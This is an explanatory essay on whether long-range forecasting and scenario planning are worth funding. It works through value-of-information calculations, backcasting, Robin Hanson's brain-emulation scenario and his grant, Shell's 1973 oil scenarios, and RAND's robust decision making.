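# Whether distant-future scenarios justify spending on long-range forecasting

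## What a forecast is for, and when it is worth paying for

Long-range forecasting tries to predict what will happen ten years or more from now. Governments, foundations and companies pay for it, along with related work such as writing scenarios and modelling climate, population or technology over many decades. Some of this research reaches to the end of the century or well beyond. Few of its funders will live to see whether it was right, so its defenders usually justify the spending by arguing that a better picture of the distant future leads to better choices now. The strength of that argument depends on the kind of picture, who uses it, and what it costs.

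### Forecasts, scenarios and projections

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, ideally with a probability and a date, that someone can later check. "There is a 30% chance that the sea will come over this wall before 2060" is a forecast, but "The sea may become a serious threat" is not, because no outcome would count against it. Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania professor who has studied forecasting for decades, complained at a conference that experts like vague phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). He also thought this vagueness made sense for well-known experts, who mostly stand to lose by committing to a number.

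*Anticipating the Future* (2025), a guide to terminology, uses "forecast" more narrowly, for quantitative estimates that statistical models produce from past and current data. That definition would exclude many estimates about the distant future, where there is little data to fit and the probabilities come from human judgment, so the wider sense is more useful here.

A scenario is a coherent description of a possible future, and it need not carry a probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, distinguishes scenarios from forecasts. Its *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* describes each scenario as one alternative image of how the future can unfold, and adds that researchers often adopt a set of them to reflect the range of uncertainty. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) notes that some studies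 use the word "scenario" for what are really best guesses. The distinction still matters because a scenario can't be proved wrong in the way a forecast can. If the future it describes never arrives, its writers can fairly reply that they only called it possible, which makes scenarios hard to evaluate and hard to reject.

A projection is what a model produces from a set of assumptions. The California Public Utilities Commission's *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* defines a climate projection as the simulated response of the climate to a scenario of future emissions, and a climate forecast as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually develop. A projection is therefore not wrong just because emissions take another path. It is close to a conditional forecast, which estimates what will follow if a stated event or policy occurs. Under the IPCC's definition, a projection becomes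 a forecast once someone labels it "most likely", and a hurried reader can do that without noticing by assuming the middle line of a chart shows what will happen.

Lead time is the time between making a forecast and the event it is about. In an example from the Centre for Humanitarian Data, a forecast of June rainfall that comes out in April has a lead time of two months. A longer lead time leaves more time to act, but it usually means a worse forecast. The economists Millner and Heyen (2017) point out in *Valuing predictability* that errors in a model compound over time, so its long-run forecasts are almost always less reliable than its short-run ones.

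### What people do with forecasts

In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) called a forecast consistent if it matches what the forecaster believes, gave it high quality if it matches what then happens, and measured its value by how much decision makers benefit from using it. *Decisions, decisions…!*, an article on weather forecasting by Palmer and Richardson (2014), opens by quoting Murphy: "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value." A forecast may be honest and accurate but have no value because nobody can act on it.

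The uses to which people put forecasts and scenarios include at least these:

- Choosing an action. Smithsonian Magazine's *One Weather Forecast Changed the Course of WWII* concerns the meteorologist who convinced the Allies to delay D-Day, the 1944 landings in Normandy.
- Warning. Weather services issue what the glossary entry American Meteorological Society's *outlook* describes: a notice that dangerous weather may develop, for people who need considerable lead time to prepare.
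- Testing a plan. A city can check its flood defences, on paper, against a scenario in which the sea rises by a metre, and see what breaks and what the repair would cost.
- Coordinating people. Governments that negotiate over emission cuts can start from the same scenarios, which is one of the purposes that the IPCC lists for them.
- Persuading. A navy that wants more ships can publish a study of the enemy fleet it expects to meet in twenty years.

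The requirements for a forecast depend on its use. Someone choosing an action needs to know how likely the event is. Someone testing a plan may need only a possible future that would do harm, without a probability. A forecast can help people coordinate as long as they all use the same figures, and it can persuade an audience as long as they believe it. A bad forecast can therefore still be useful for some purposes, and a customer may still want it after learning that it is bad.

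### The general and the monthly weather

The best-known case comes from Kenneth Arrow, who spent part of the Second World War as an American weather officer and later won the Nobel prize in economics. According to Marginal Revolution's *Kenneth Arrow, weather officer* (2018), which quotes a history by Till Düppe and E. Roy Weintraub, he was commissioned in September 1943 and was then at a weather research facility in Asheville, North Carolina. Some of his colleagues had to forecast the weather for the following month, which then counted as long range. The young statisticians in the service decided to test the forecasting methods. According to *Kenneth J. Arrow* (1986), a chapter in a volume in his honour, they compared the methods with a simple benchmark, the historical average for the date in question.

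Arrow recalled that the forecasts "differed in no way from chance". The forecasters agreed and asked to stop making them. They were told that the Commanding General was "well aware that the forecasts are no good" but needed them "for planning purposes". Arrow gave this reply from memory in an essay for the collection *Eminent Economists*, and Mike Norman Economics' *Why economic forecasting is such a worthless waste of time* (2014) reproduces the passage. In another version of the story, the task was to predict the number of rainy days over combat areas, the reply took six months to arrive, and the group continued its work.

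The general may have had a reason to want the forecasts anyway. An air force that plans a month ahead needs some figure for how many days it can fly. Fuel, crews and spare parts all have to match that figure, and planners who each make their own guess will get in one another's way. A shared forecast could therefore have helped them coordinate even if it had no accuracy. But this does not justify the forecasting group. The statisticians had compared its forecasts with historical averages, which any clerk could have copied and sent round for almost nothing, with the same coordinating effect and no loss of accuracy.

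The army's weather service may still have been useful. 12th Army Group's *Report on and Recommendations for Weather Service with the Ground Forces* (1945) judged that the mobile weather service working with American ground troops in Europe had been of considerable value in both planning and execution. This is a satisfied user's opinion rather than a test, but it comes from people who had to decide whether to move or delay operations.

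At Asheville, Arrow also found a way to route aircraft over the North Atlantic that used high-altitude winds to save fuel. According to Marginal Revolution's extract, the military did not act on the idea at the time, and it became standard practice only after the war. In a 1995 interview, which appears in Conversable Economist's *weather economics and ken arrow* (2014), Arrow said he had never traced his influence on what airlines actually did. The military was eager for monthly forecasts that had no accuracy, but it did not use a sound method for routing aircraft. As far as the record shows, neither improved any flights during the war.

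### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the case for spending on the distant future because it helps people choose now has four steps:

1. The distant scenario carries information about earlier events.
2. That information changes a decision.
3. The changed decision gives a better result than the original one would have given.
4. The gain exceeds the cost of the work, and it beats what the same money would have done elsewhere.

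Suppose a port authority has to set the height of a new quay, and a research group offers to describe what the coast will be like in 2100. The description is worth paying for only if it is relevant to the decades when the quay will be in use and changes the height the authority chooses. The new height also has to turn out better on average, which it won't if the research is misleading and the authority builds for a sea level that never occurs. Finally, the saving has to be larger than the research bill, and there must be no better use for the money.

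The argument fails if any one step fails. The general's monthly forecasts failed at the first step because they held no information beyond the historical average. Arrow's wind routes failed at the second because no wartime pilot flew differently. The comparison in the last step is probably the easiest to forget. A project that returns twice its cost is still a poor grant if the funder turned down another that would have returned five times as much.

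An important subject does not by itself make a forecast worth paying for. A catastrophe in 2100 might matter more than anything a government now faces, but a study of it might still not change what anyone does. Similarly, Daniel S. Wilks of Cornell University argues that the economic case for research in his field, the atmospheric sciences, ultimately rests on whether people can and do use the forecasts to make decisions. At the conference that Harvard Kennedy School covered, Ezra Karger, director of research at the Forecasting Research Institute, said that researchers often begin from the academic literature when they should begin from questions that policymakers care about and ask how forecasting can help.

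People also buy forecasts for reassurance. Millner and Heyen remark that not knowing the long run can cause distress and paralyse planning, and that pundits, futurologists and astrologers offer the certainty that science cannot. Reassurance may well be worth something to the buyer, but it is different from better decisions, so a funder who claims to be improving decisions cannot count it as a benefit.

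### Putting a number on it

Decision theory has a measure of how much a forecast improves a choice. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after learning something, compared with choosing without it. Millner and Heyen trace the general theory to work by David Blackwell in 1953 and by Jacob Marschak and Koichi Miyasawa in 1968. Economic estimates of what weather forecasts are worth go back further, to Anders Ångström in 1919. When the aim is to keep costs down, the formula is

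$$\text{VOI} = \min_a E\left[C(a,s)\right] - E_f\left[\min_a E\left[C(a,s) \mid f\right]\right]$$

Here *a* is the action, *s* is the state of the world that occurs, *C* is the cost of that action in that state, and *f* is the forecast. The left-hand term is the expected cost of the best action without a forecast. The right-hand term is the expected cost when the decision maker sees the forecast before choosing the best action, averaged over all the forecasts that might arrive. Before counting the price of the forecast, the difference is never negative for someone who reads forecasts correctly, because they can always ignore them.

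Suppose a town has to build a sea wall. A low wall costs 10 million and a high wall 25 million. The probability of high seas during the life of the wall is 0.3, and high seas would do 40 million of damage behind the low wall and none behind the high one.

| | No high seas (probability 0.7) | High seas (probability 0.3) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 50 | 22 |
| High wall | 25 | 25 | 25 |

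Without a forecast, the town should build the low wall, which has an expected cost of 22 and a 30% chance of turning out to be the wrong choice.

A perfect forecast would let the town build high when high seas are coming and low otherwise. The expected cost would drop from 22 to 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 10 = 14.5, so the forecast is worth 7.5. No research on the sea can be worth more than that to this town for this decision.

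Now suppose the forecast is right 70% of the time, whether or not high seas are coming. A forecast of "high" then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and half of those forecasts are false alarms. A 50% chance of high seas still raises the expected cost of the low wall to 30, so the town builds the high wall for 25. After a forecast of "low", the chance of high seas is only about 16%, so the town builds the low wall, at an expected cost of about 16.2. The average cost over both forecasts is 19.9, so the forecast is worth 2.1.

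A forecast that is right 55% of the time has zero value to the town. A forecast of "high" raises the probability of high seas from 0.30 to about 0.34, but the low wall then still has an expected cost of only 23.75, against 25 for the high one, so the town builds low whatever the forecast is. If it followed the forecast anyway, its expected cost would be 22.6, which is higher than with no forecast.

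The high wall costs 15 more and saves 40 if high seas come, so it is worth building once their probability passes 15/40, or 0.375. Forecasters call this the cost-loss rule. *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), says that users gain most if they protect themselves whenever the probability exceeds the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss. The centre also rates forecasts on a scale from 0, no better than knowing the climate, to 1, perfect knowledge. On that scale the 70% forecast scores 0.28 for this town, and any forecast of this type that is right less than about 58% of the time scores 0.

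A 70% success rate doesn't by itself make a forecast valuable. High seas have a probability of only 0.3 in this town, so a forecaster who always predicts calm seas will be right 70% of the time, but the service is worth nothing. A forecast's value also depends on the user's costs. If a neighbouring town faces the same sea but can get its high wall for 23, the 55% forecast does change its choice, and is worth 0.36. This is one reason Wilks prefers probability forecasts, which let each user combine the chance of high seas with its own costs.

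The 70% forecast is worth 2.1 million to the town before subtracting the price of the research. If it costs 3 million, the town should decline it. If it costs 1 million, the net gain is 1.1 million, and the town can then consider what else 1 million would buy. All of this assumes that the forecast arrives before construction starts, that building the wall is irreversible, and that the town knows both the 0.3 and the 70%. A weather service can estimate such figures from its records, but for a forecast of the coast fifty years from now they are largely guesses, and much of the dispute over long-range work is about who gets to make them.

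The parties to that dispute hold five main views. One is that people can learn something about earlier events from a distant scenario, because an end state limits the paths that can lead to it. Many scenario planners claim less, and say that scenarios are worth paying for because they help people prepare for surprises and find robust choices, whether or not any of the scenarios comes true. Millner and Heyen argue that short-range forecasts, issued repeatedly as events approach, often provide most of the benefit. Harsher critics think that forecasting research has had enough time to prove itself and has improved too few decisions for the money spent on it. Longtermists, who regard improving the long-term future as a key moral priority, see the distant future itself as the reason to forecast, because they think so much of what matters lies there.

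## The view that a distant scenario tells us about earlier events

Some people expect a study of the year 2090 to improve decisions made now. They argue that its readers can rule out some of the ways that future could come about, see what the remaining ones have in common, and adjust their plans.

### How an end state bears on the years before it

Some distant outcomes require particular earlier steps. If a country is to run entirely on wind and solar power in 2060, it will probably need long transmission lines from its windy regions to its cities. If a line takes fifteen years to plan and build, the last applications have to go in by 2045, so a planner who knows only the end state can infer something about the 2040s.

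Physical and economic limits often fix an end state more firmly than the route to it. We can predict that a cup of hot coffee will cool to room temperature, even though nobody can trace the currents in it. Similarly, if anyone can enter a trade, profits tend to fall to the level that just keeps firms in business, whichever firms enter first. A person deciding whether to join the trade can use that knowledge without knowing the order of events.

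The value of a near-term option also depends on what it leads to. Economists work this out by backward induction, which means settling the last choice first and then moving back to the present. Suppose a company is building an isolated railway, and narrow track would cost 10 million less than standard track. If the line ever joins the national network, the company will have to either convert its narrow track for 40 million or lose 60 million in through traffic. It would convert, so narrow track would then cost it an extra 40 million. Ignoring interest, the company should therefore lay standard track today if the chance of a junction is above 25%. It can make this decision without knowing how the junction would come about.

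An end state can also supply signposts, which are near-term observations chosen in advance to show which future is approaching. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) described a world in which computers run working copies of human brains. In an interview transcribed in Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing* (2016), the investor David Gardner asked him to work backwards from that world and name signs to watch for. Hanson named three technologies that it requires: cheap and fast parallel computers, brain scans in fine spatial and chemical detail, and computer models of every kind of brain cell. Stalled progress on any of them would count against his scenario.

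Some of these signposts are stronger evidence than others. Computers would probably get cheaper in most futures, so cheaper computers are only weak evidence for Hanson's scenario. A full set of brain-cell models would be stronger evidence, because few other futures require one. Hanson also listed rapid progress in other kinds of AI as a sign against his scenario, since such systems might reach human ability first. In 2016 he estimated that, at past rates of progress, they would take two to four centuries to do so. AI has advanced much faster since then, so by his signposts the scenario now looks less likely.

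### What the probabilities allow

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how closely a distant state is linked to an earlier event. Let E be the event that the country approves its new transmission lines by 2035, with a probability of 0.3. Let F be the state in which it runs entirely on wind and sun in 2060. Suppose F has a probability of 0.2 if the country approves the lines and 0.02 if it doesn't. Then

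$$P(E \mid F) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.02 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.06}{0.074} \approx 0.81$$

In other words, the country approved the lines in about 81% of the futures in which it ends up with wind and solar power. The figure is so high because F is ten times as likely with the lines as without them. If F has other routes, it falls quickly:

| Probability of F without E | Probability of E, given F |
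|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.81 |
| 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 |

In the top row, E is strictly necessary for F. In the third row, engineers have found a second route to F, perhaps through local grids with large batteries, so F is much weaker evidence for E. In the bottom row, F is equally likely with or without E, so it provides no evidence about E.

The bottom row is a problem for the argument from limits. Coffee reaches room temperature whether or not anyone stirs it, so nobody can tell from its final temperature whether it was stirred. The more firmly a limit fixes the end state regardless of the route, the less we can learn about the route from the end state. The end state can still matter to a choice made now because of its costs and benefits, as the junction does to the railway company, but it gives the company no reason to think any earlier event more likely.

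Nobody has observed F, either. The figure of 0.81 applies only to someone who knows that the country will run on wind and sun in 2060. Reading a scenario, however carefully imagined, shows only that somebody can describe such a country, which is not evidence that it will exist. Before any observation, F has a probability of 0.074. If F doesn't happen, the probability that the country approved the lines is about 0.26. Averaging 0.81 and 0.26, weighted by the probabilities that F does and doesn't happen, gives 0.3, the same probability the planner started with.

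Any gain must therefore come from inferences that people could already have drawn but haven't. Suppose the planner asks some engineers how likely F is, and they answer 0.15 because the prices of solar panels and batteries are falling. That answer doesn't fit the planner's other figures. If F has a probability of 0.2 with the lines and 0.02 without them, its overall probability is 0.15 only if the probability of approval is about 0.72. The planner may be too pessimistic about approval or may have missed some ways to reach F without the lines, or the engineers may be too optimistic about 2060.

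The arithmetic shows that the figures cannot all be right, but not which one is wrong. A cable manufacturer that would build a new factory if approval had an even chance now has a reason to look into the discrepancy. The new evidence came from the engineers and their prices. The scenario gave them and the planner the same question to answer, which is a real benefit, but a smaller one than its supporters sometimes claim.

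### Backcasting

Backcasting turns the search for earlier steps into a procedure. It starts from a chosen future state and works backwards to the steps that would lead to it. Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, published an early example in 1976. He compared a "hard" path for American energy, which relied on large power stations, with a "soft" path of efficiency and renewable sources, and he followed both to 2025. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, coined the term "energy backcasting" in 1982 and credited Lovins with the "backwards-looking analysis" behind it. In a 1990 paper Robinson set out six steps:

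1. Decide what the study is for and how far ahead it should look.
2. Turn that purpose into goals, constraints and numerical targets for the final year.
3. Describe the present system.
4. Specify the outside conditions, such as population growth, that the study takes as given.
5. Build a scenario that connects the present to the final year, and revise it until its parts agree.
6. Work out its social, economic and environmental effects, compare them with the goals, and repeat the analysis if they conflict.

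Suppose a region uses 100 units of energy a year, of which 10 come from renewable sources. It wants to use 80 units in 2056, all of them renewable, so it has to add 70 units of renewable supply in 30 years. If its builders can add at most 3 units a year, the work takes a little over 23 years, and construction at full pace has to start by 2032. If they can add only 2 units a year, the work takes 35 years, so the region must find more builders, use less energy or accept a later date.

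Both results match the purpose of backcasting given on Process Arts, a wiki that quotes a definition by Paehlke. That purpose is to find out whether a desired future is physically feasible and which policies it would require. The end point is usually 25 to 50 years away. Kok (2011) contrasts backcasting scenarios, which are normative and often trace paths to more or less desirable futures, with exploratory scenarios, which often aim to raise awareness or stimulate creative thinking.

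The Cynefin Co, a consultancy, counts Karl Dreborg's 1996 article *Essence of Backcasting* among the defining articles on the method. Dreborg thought backcasting suited complex, long-term problems that call for major change, especially where the dominant trends are part of the problem. In such cases, a forecast that extends the trend describes the outcome people want to avoid. WikiEducator's *Backcasting explained* gives the example of a government agency that projects a 50% rise in road traffic over ten years and builds roads to match. The new roads then help to cause that traffic. If the agency had aimed to cut traffic by 20%, it would have planned for just over half as many vehicles.

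The same feedback can work in favour of a backcast. Blog of the APA's *Backcasting* (2026) points out that a scenario becomes more likely if enough people work towards it. The scenario then affects earlier events by changing what people try to do, even if it was unlikely at first. Backcasting works best for someone with the power to act on the result, such as a transport ministry. A reader with no influence over the outcome learns only what would have to happen if others pursued the goal.

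As the table of probabilities shows, backcasting has a weakness. Working backwards from a goal produces only one way of reaching it, and analysts who find that route convincing may mistake its steps for requirements, even if another route would skip half of them. They can reduce this risk by building several routes to the same goal and looking for steps that appear in all of them. If every workable route to a wind and solar grid needs new transmission lines, the case for building the lines is much stronger than a single plan could make it.

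A backward path can also look reasonable at every step and still be one that nobody would follow. To check for this, the futurist Andy Hines and his colleagues worked in both directions. They divided their scenarios for 2090 into 12 categories of drivers and carried each driver back to 2060 and then to 2035. They then forecast forward from 2035 to 2060 and compared the results for plausibility. If the forward forecast ends somewhere else, the backward reasoning contains an error. However, the check depends on the same people's judgment, so it catches inconsistencies better than shared mistakes. The team also relied on a confident forecast when it left out a 2035 version of its baseline because it thought the baseline would "surely have degraded by then".

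### Robin Hanson's brain emulations

Hanson's book is probably the most detailed attempt to derive a distant society from a single assumption. He assumes that, perhaps within a century, it becomes cheap to scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer, which he calls an em, short for emulation. An em has the mental habits of the person it came from, but a company can copy it and run it fast or slow. Hanson then applies standard results from physics, computer science, economics and other social sciences to work out a consistent scenario.

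Hanson's argument about wages is a good example. If an em earns more than it costs to rent the hardware that runs it, making another copy is profitable, and it stays profitable until there are enough copies to push wages down close to the hardware cost. Hanson expects almost all wages to be within a factor of about four of that cost by the time 1,000 people have had their brains scanned and 1,000 useful tweaks to the models exist. He infers that ems will work most of the time, perhaps 12 hours a day.

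Other details come from physics. If a human reacts in about a tenth of a second, an em running a thousand times faster reacts in a tenth of a millisecond. Light travels about 30 kilometres in that time, so a signal can reach an em 15 kilometres away and return. Hanson gives 15 kilometres as the distance within which such ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality, which fits his picture of ems crowded into a few dense cities.

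Some of the social conclusions have weaker support. Hanson thinks that growing wealth has loosened the strict values of farming societies, so ems on subsistence wages would return to those values. Interviewed by Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he conceded that an assumption behind this was questionable, though "plausible-enough". He also makes some assumptions for convenience, so not every detail is a forecast. According to the rule quoted in Anders Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, he picks the most likely option where one stands out, and otherwise tends to choose a simple one that is easier to analyse.

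Hanson also told Fitch that he studies the settled state of the em era, not the transition to it, because the settled state should be easier to understand. In a 2015 grant proposal, attached to George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*, he had explained why the transition is hard to understand. A partial or near emulation seems to be worth far less than a complete one, so the change is likely to be abrupt. On the website Daily Speculations, he added that his forecasts hardly depend on when the transition comes, as long as society doesn't change too much before then.

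This makes *The Age of Em* an awkward example for people who hope to learn about earlier events. Hanson chose the part of the future that depends least on what precedes it, so, as the coffee example shows, we can infer little from it about what happens beforehand. A few earlier steps do follow from it. He expects the first scans to destroy the original brain, so the first ems must come from people who accept that, in a place that allows it. A legislature could debate a law allowing such scans long before anyone built the scanner. Apart from the three technologies, though, a decision maker in the 2020s will find few things in the book to look for.

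Hanson never claimed that the whole scenario was likely. According to Fitch, he put the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand, and he told Gardner that the probability of all his claims together was "ridiculously low". A forecast with such low odds can still be mostly right. If a book makes 31 claims and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are right is just below one in a thousand, but on average about 25 of them would be right. Critics can also misuse this arithmetic by cutting a forecast into many steps and forgetting that success at one step often makes the next more likely, which can make almost anything look impossible.

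The book also gives a more generous estimate. Hanson expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10% without assuming they held. Both figures would be hard to score because people could disagree about what counts as useful.

Hanson acknowledged that detail can mislead. A detailed story is always less probable than any one of its parts, yet he told Fitch that readers often find a thesis more plausible when a writer surrounds it with details, even if those details are not evidence for it. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) describes a related danger in government. Planners who work from a single scenario are more likely to anchor on it, so that their first estimate distorts all later ones, and even planners with several scenarios often fix on one. Hanson defended his book by saying that he almost never combined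 several details to reach a further conclusion, so a reader could reject many of them and most of the book would still hold.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, thought one of the foundations was wrong. He argued in Econlib (2016) that everything depends on which people companies choose to copy, and that no standard academic theory covers that choice. He expected companies to copy the most robot-like people and treat the copies as slaves, in which case at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong.

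Hanson partly answered this in the book, where he wrote that slavery is possible but that low wages remove most of the profit from owning a slave. He also agreed with some of Caplan's picture, telling Fitch that the em economy would favour conformists who accept their place in large organisations. Their disagreement may therefore be narrower than the figure of 90% suggests. Still, Caplan identified a real limit to Hanson's defence, because even if the details do not depend on one another, many of them can fail together if they depend on the same premise.

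### Paying for an unlikely scenario

Hanson's main reply to doubts about probability is that analyzing what would follow from a scenario can be useful even if the scenario probably won't happen. He told Gardner that the future is important enough to deserve a hundred books on a hundred scenarios, each with a 1% chance. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he suggested that analysts apply standard theory to each scenario while betting markets estimate which technologies are likely to arrive and when. According to AI Impacts, a research group, he thinks futurists should spread their effort roughly in proportion to how likely each scenario is, with some extra weight for extreme consequences.

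The reply is right that a low probability lowers the value of a study without making it worthless, because the consequences may be large enough to compensate. But a study that costs $277,435 and applies only to a future with a 1% chance has to improve decisions in that future by about $27.7 million to break even. A hundred such studies would cost about $27.7 million, and if their scenarios were mutually exclusive and covered every possibility, one of them would describe what happened. Readers would still need signposts to tell which one in time to act on it.

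The grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $277,435 for Hanson's next project, a study of a future in which human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of ordinary software, with no single group in control. Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* dates the three-year award to June 2016 and includes in the total $12,910 that the funder added in 2017. Hanson noted in his proposal that nobody had intentionally funded his earlier work on *The Age of Em*, which had needed little besides a tenured professor's time.

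Hanson justified the new project by arguing, in the proposal that George Mason University submitted, that solutions to the risks of AI should depend on the circumstances in which the problems arise. Solutions that work in many circumstances are attractive but can be expensive, so learning more about the circumstances helps people target their efforts. He also wanted to describe the future before judging it because, he told Gardner, people are quick to recommend policies and should first have some idea of what would happen if they did nothing.

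The software scenario was also more useful than the em scenario for identifying earlier events. Software that falls short of human ability is already worth a lot of money, so analysts should be able to study economic data from the intermediate stages. Hanson planned to collect models of software costs and programmer productivity, then apply them to systems close to human level. He expected this transition to be easier to forecast than the em transition and said he might focus more on the period before and during it.

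Open Philanthropy gave Hanson a grant to analyse his scenario, though it did not think the scenario was necessarily the most likely one. It expected the work to produce useful data and analysis that might help its own thinking about AI more generally, and to give others a model for analysing other scenarios. It also believed that Hanson would not do the work soon without the grant. Its main worry was that the scenario might turn out to have been foreseeably very unlikely, for example because advanced AI was very different from other software. It took the risk because it saw value in having many scenarios analysed.

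Other supporters of this kind of research have made broader claims. Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]* argued that the best amount of effort to spend on thinking about the future is not close to zero. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help a funder choose between this project and another. A reviewer for the non-profit Future of Life Institute hoped that such studies might help people make choices that lead to a future they want.

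Open Philanthropy's reasons don't extend to such choices. It published three questions for following up on the grant: whether Hanson had found a research assistant and how their work together had gone, what progress he had made on the book, and whether Open Philanthropy found that progress useful or insightful. Research can get favourable answers to all three questions without changing any decisions.

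## The view that scenarios prepare people rather than predict

People who write scenarios for companies and governments usually claim less than Hanson or the supporters of backcasting. They think a scenario succeeds if its readers plan better and recognise change sooner, even if the future it describes never arrives. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) says that scenarios help people prepare for a range of futures. Shell, the oil company that made the method famous, describes its scenarios as lenses that improve people's judgment and keep them alert to uncertainty (Shell, 2013). Jefferson (2022) adds that scenarios can bring out opportunities and technological barriers, drawing on fifty years of writing them for Shell and others in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*.

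A scenario that turns out wrong can still help because different futures often put the same strain on a plan. Suppose a hospital rehearses a week without mains electricity after a storm and finds that its generator doesn't run the lifts. If it connects the lifts to the generator, it will cope better with any long power cut, including one caused by a flood or a strike. Its staff may also see the next cut coming sooner because they have already discussed the warning signs. But if the hospital responds to the rehearsal only by buying storm shutters, they won't help when the power fails for another reason.

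### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

Pierre Wack, who led much of Shell's scenario work in the 1970s, distrusted forecasts because they are usually about right but fail in the years when a company most needs them. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argued that they fail then because forecasters tend to assume tomorrow will resemble today. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was for the American economy to grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

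Since 1965, Shell had used a computerised system to plan six years ahead, but many of its projects had longer lead times. Its planners therefore tried looking 15 years ahead, and some studied the year 2000. They concluded that the oil market, which had long favoured buyers, would soon favour sellers, and that Middle Eastern producers would limit their output.

Wack's early scenarios did not help managers much. At Shell's French company, his team combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's rules for the oil trade, into four possible futures. In 1971, Shell's central planners wrote another four: growth as usual, a tripling of producing countries' tax, slow growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. Top managers did not know how to use them. Wack came to think that such scenarios only put numbers on uncertainties everyone already knew about.

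The planners then studied the main oil exporters, whose choices would determine supply, and sorted them by the size of their reserves and by how much oil income they could usefully spend at home. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not spend the money, while Indonesia needed the money but had too little oil. No exporter had both ample reserves and a strong reason to pump them quickly, so Wack expected supply to tighten. He called such a consequence a "predetermined element" because it follows from events that have already happened or almost certainly will. In the same way, heavy rain on the upper Ganges means that high water will reach the cities downstream over the following days.

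In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios. One family assumed an oil supply crisis in 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate a price agreement, and followed three possible responses. The other showed managers how much would have to go right for business to continue as usual. Its "three-miracles" scenario required huge oil finds in every region at once, exporters willing to exchange their reserves for money they couldn't use, and no war, accident or surge in demand. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of the necessary finds. If the chances were independent, the probability of making those finds in just four regions would be below 1%.

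The presentation impressed top management, but Wack later judged that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had acted on it. For the 1973 scenarios, he therefore tried to change how managers saw their business. His team warned the exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told the refiners that refining was about to become a low-growth industry. Since nobody knew when the crisis would come, the planners simulated it before, during and after an economic downturn. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, which delayed the crisis by 5 and 15 years, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a crisis that didn't come.

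The oil embargo began that October, and prices soared. According to Wack, managers across the group then had a common picture of what was happening, and Shell gave its national companies more freedom to respond in their own ways.

### How much credit the scenarios deserve

The management magazine strategy+business has written that the scenarios gave Shell's directors advance warning of the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 collapse of the oil market and the fall of the Soviet Union. The historian Jenny Andersson examined the company's scenario archives for *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) and found "considerable hyperbole" in this kind of management writing. She notes that BP, a rival oil company, also foresaw in a study that the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) would restrict supply. Any advantage Shell gained must therefore have come from how its managers responded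 to the danger.

Credit within Shell is also less clear than the popular story suggests. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) attributes the company's first oil-price scenarios to Ted Newland and Henk Alkema, who sent them to senior executives by mid-1971. Shell brought in Wack at about that time to get the executives to pay attention. Wilkinson and Kupers are former Shell employees who admire the practice, but they report that top managers largely ignored the company's scenarios in the 1980s and that Shell nearly ended the practice at least three times.

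Andersson also thinks Shell used the scenarios to influence people outside the company. Its planners showed the early ones to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC. Wack describes the same presentations as a service to governments. Both may be right, but a scenario that persuades a government can benefit an oil company whether or not it helps anyone to plan.

The best-known part of the story also relied more on prediction than its admirers usually admit. By 1973, Wack's team no longer treated a supply crisis as one possibility among several. He wrote that "we knew it would happen", though not when. This was a forecast, and it came true. If exporters had kept pumping freely until 1988, as in the longer phantom scenario, Shell might have missed years of profitable expansion, and few people would now cite its scenarios as a success.

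We can't tell how Shell would have done without scenarios. Its share of the world's oil and gas fell from 10% before the crises of the 1970s to less than 2% by 2013, but producing countries were taking control of their own oil, so the fall is weak evidence of the quality of its planning. A fair test would compare Shell with a similar company that faced the same events without using scenarios.

### Testing a plan against thousands of futures

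Shell's planners eventually settled on two scenarios at a time. Readers lost track when there were six or seven, and managers tended to treat the middle one as a best guess when there were three. Two scenarios are easier to remember but leave out nearly everything that could happen.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, tried to solve this problem with computers. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, argued that any small set of stories about the distant future is bound to be wrong, and that the choice of stories can bias the conclusions. People tend to prefer stories that turn on one dramatic event, for example, so they may overlook problems that build up slowly. Lempert and his colleagues also complained that scenario planning provides no systematic way to compare policies. Their alternative, robust decision making, looks for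 a robust choice, an option that does acceptably well across many futures, whether or not it is best in any one. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. List the available policies, the main uncertainties, and the standards by which different people would judge the results. Build a computer model that connects them.
2. Propose a policy and run it through hundreds to millions of possible futures.
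3. Search for the futures in which it does much worse than another policy would have done.
4. Revise the policy, often by adding a rule for changing course when a signpost appears, and run it again.
5. Ask people to think of surprises and add those to the model. Then describe the futures in which the policy still fails, so that decision makers know what they are betting against.

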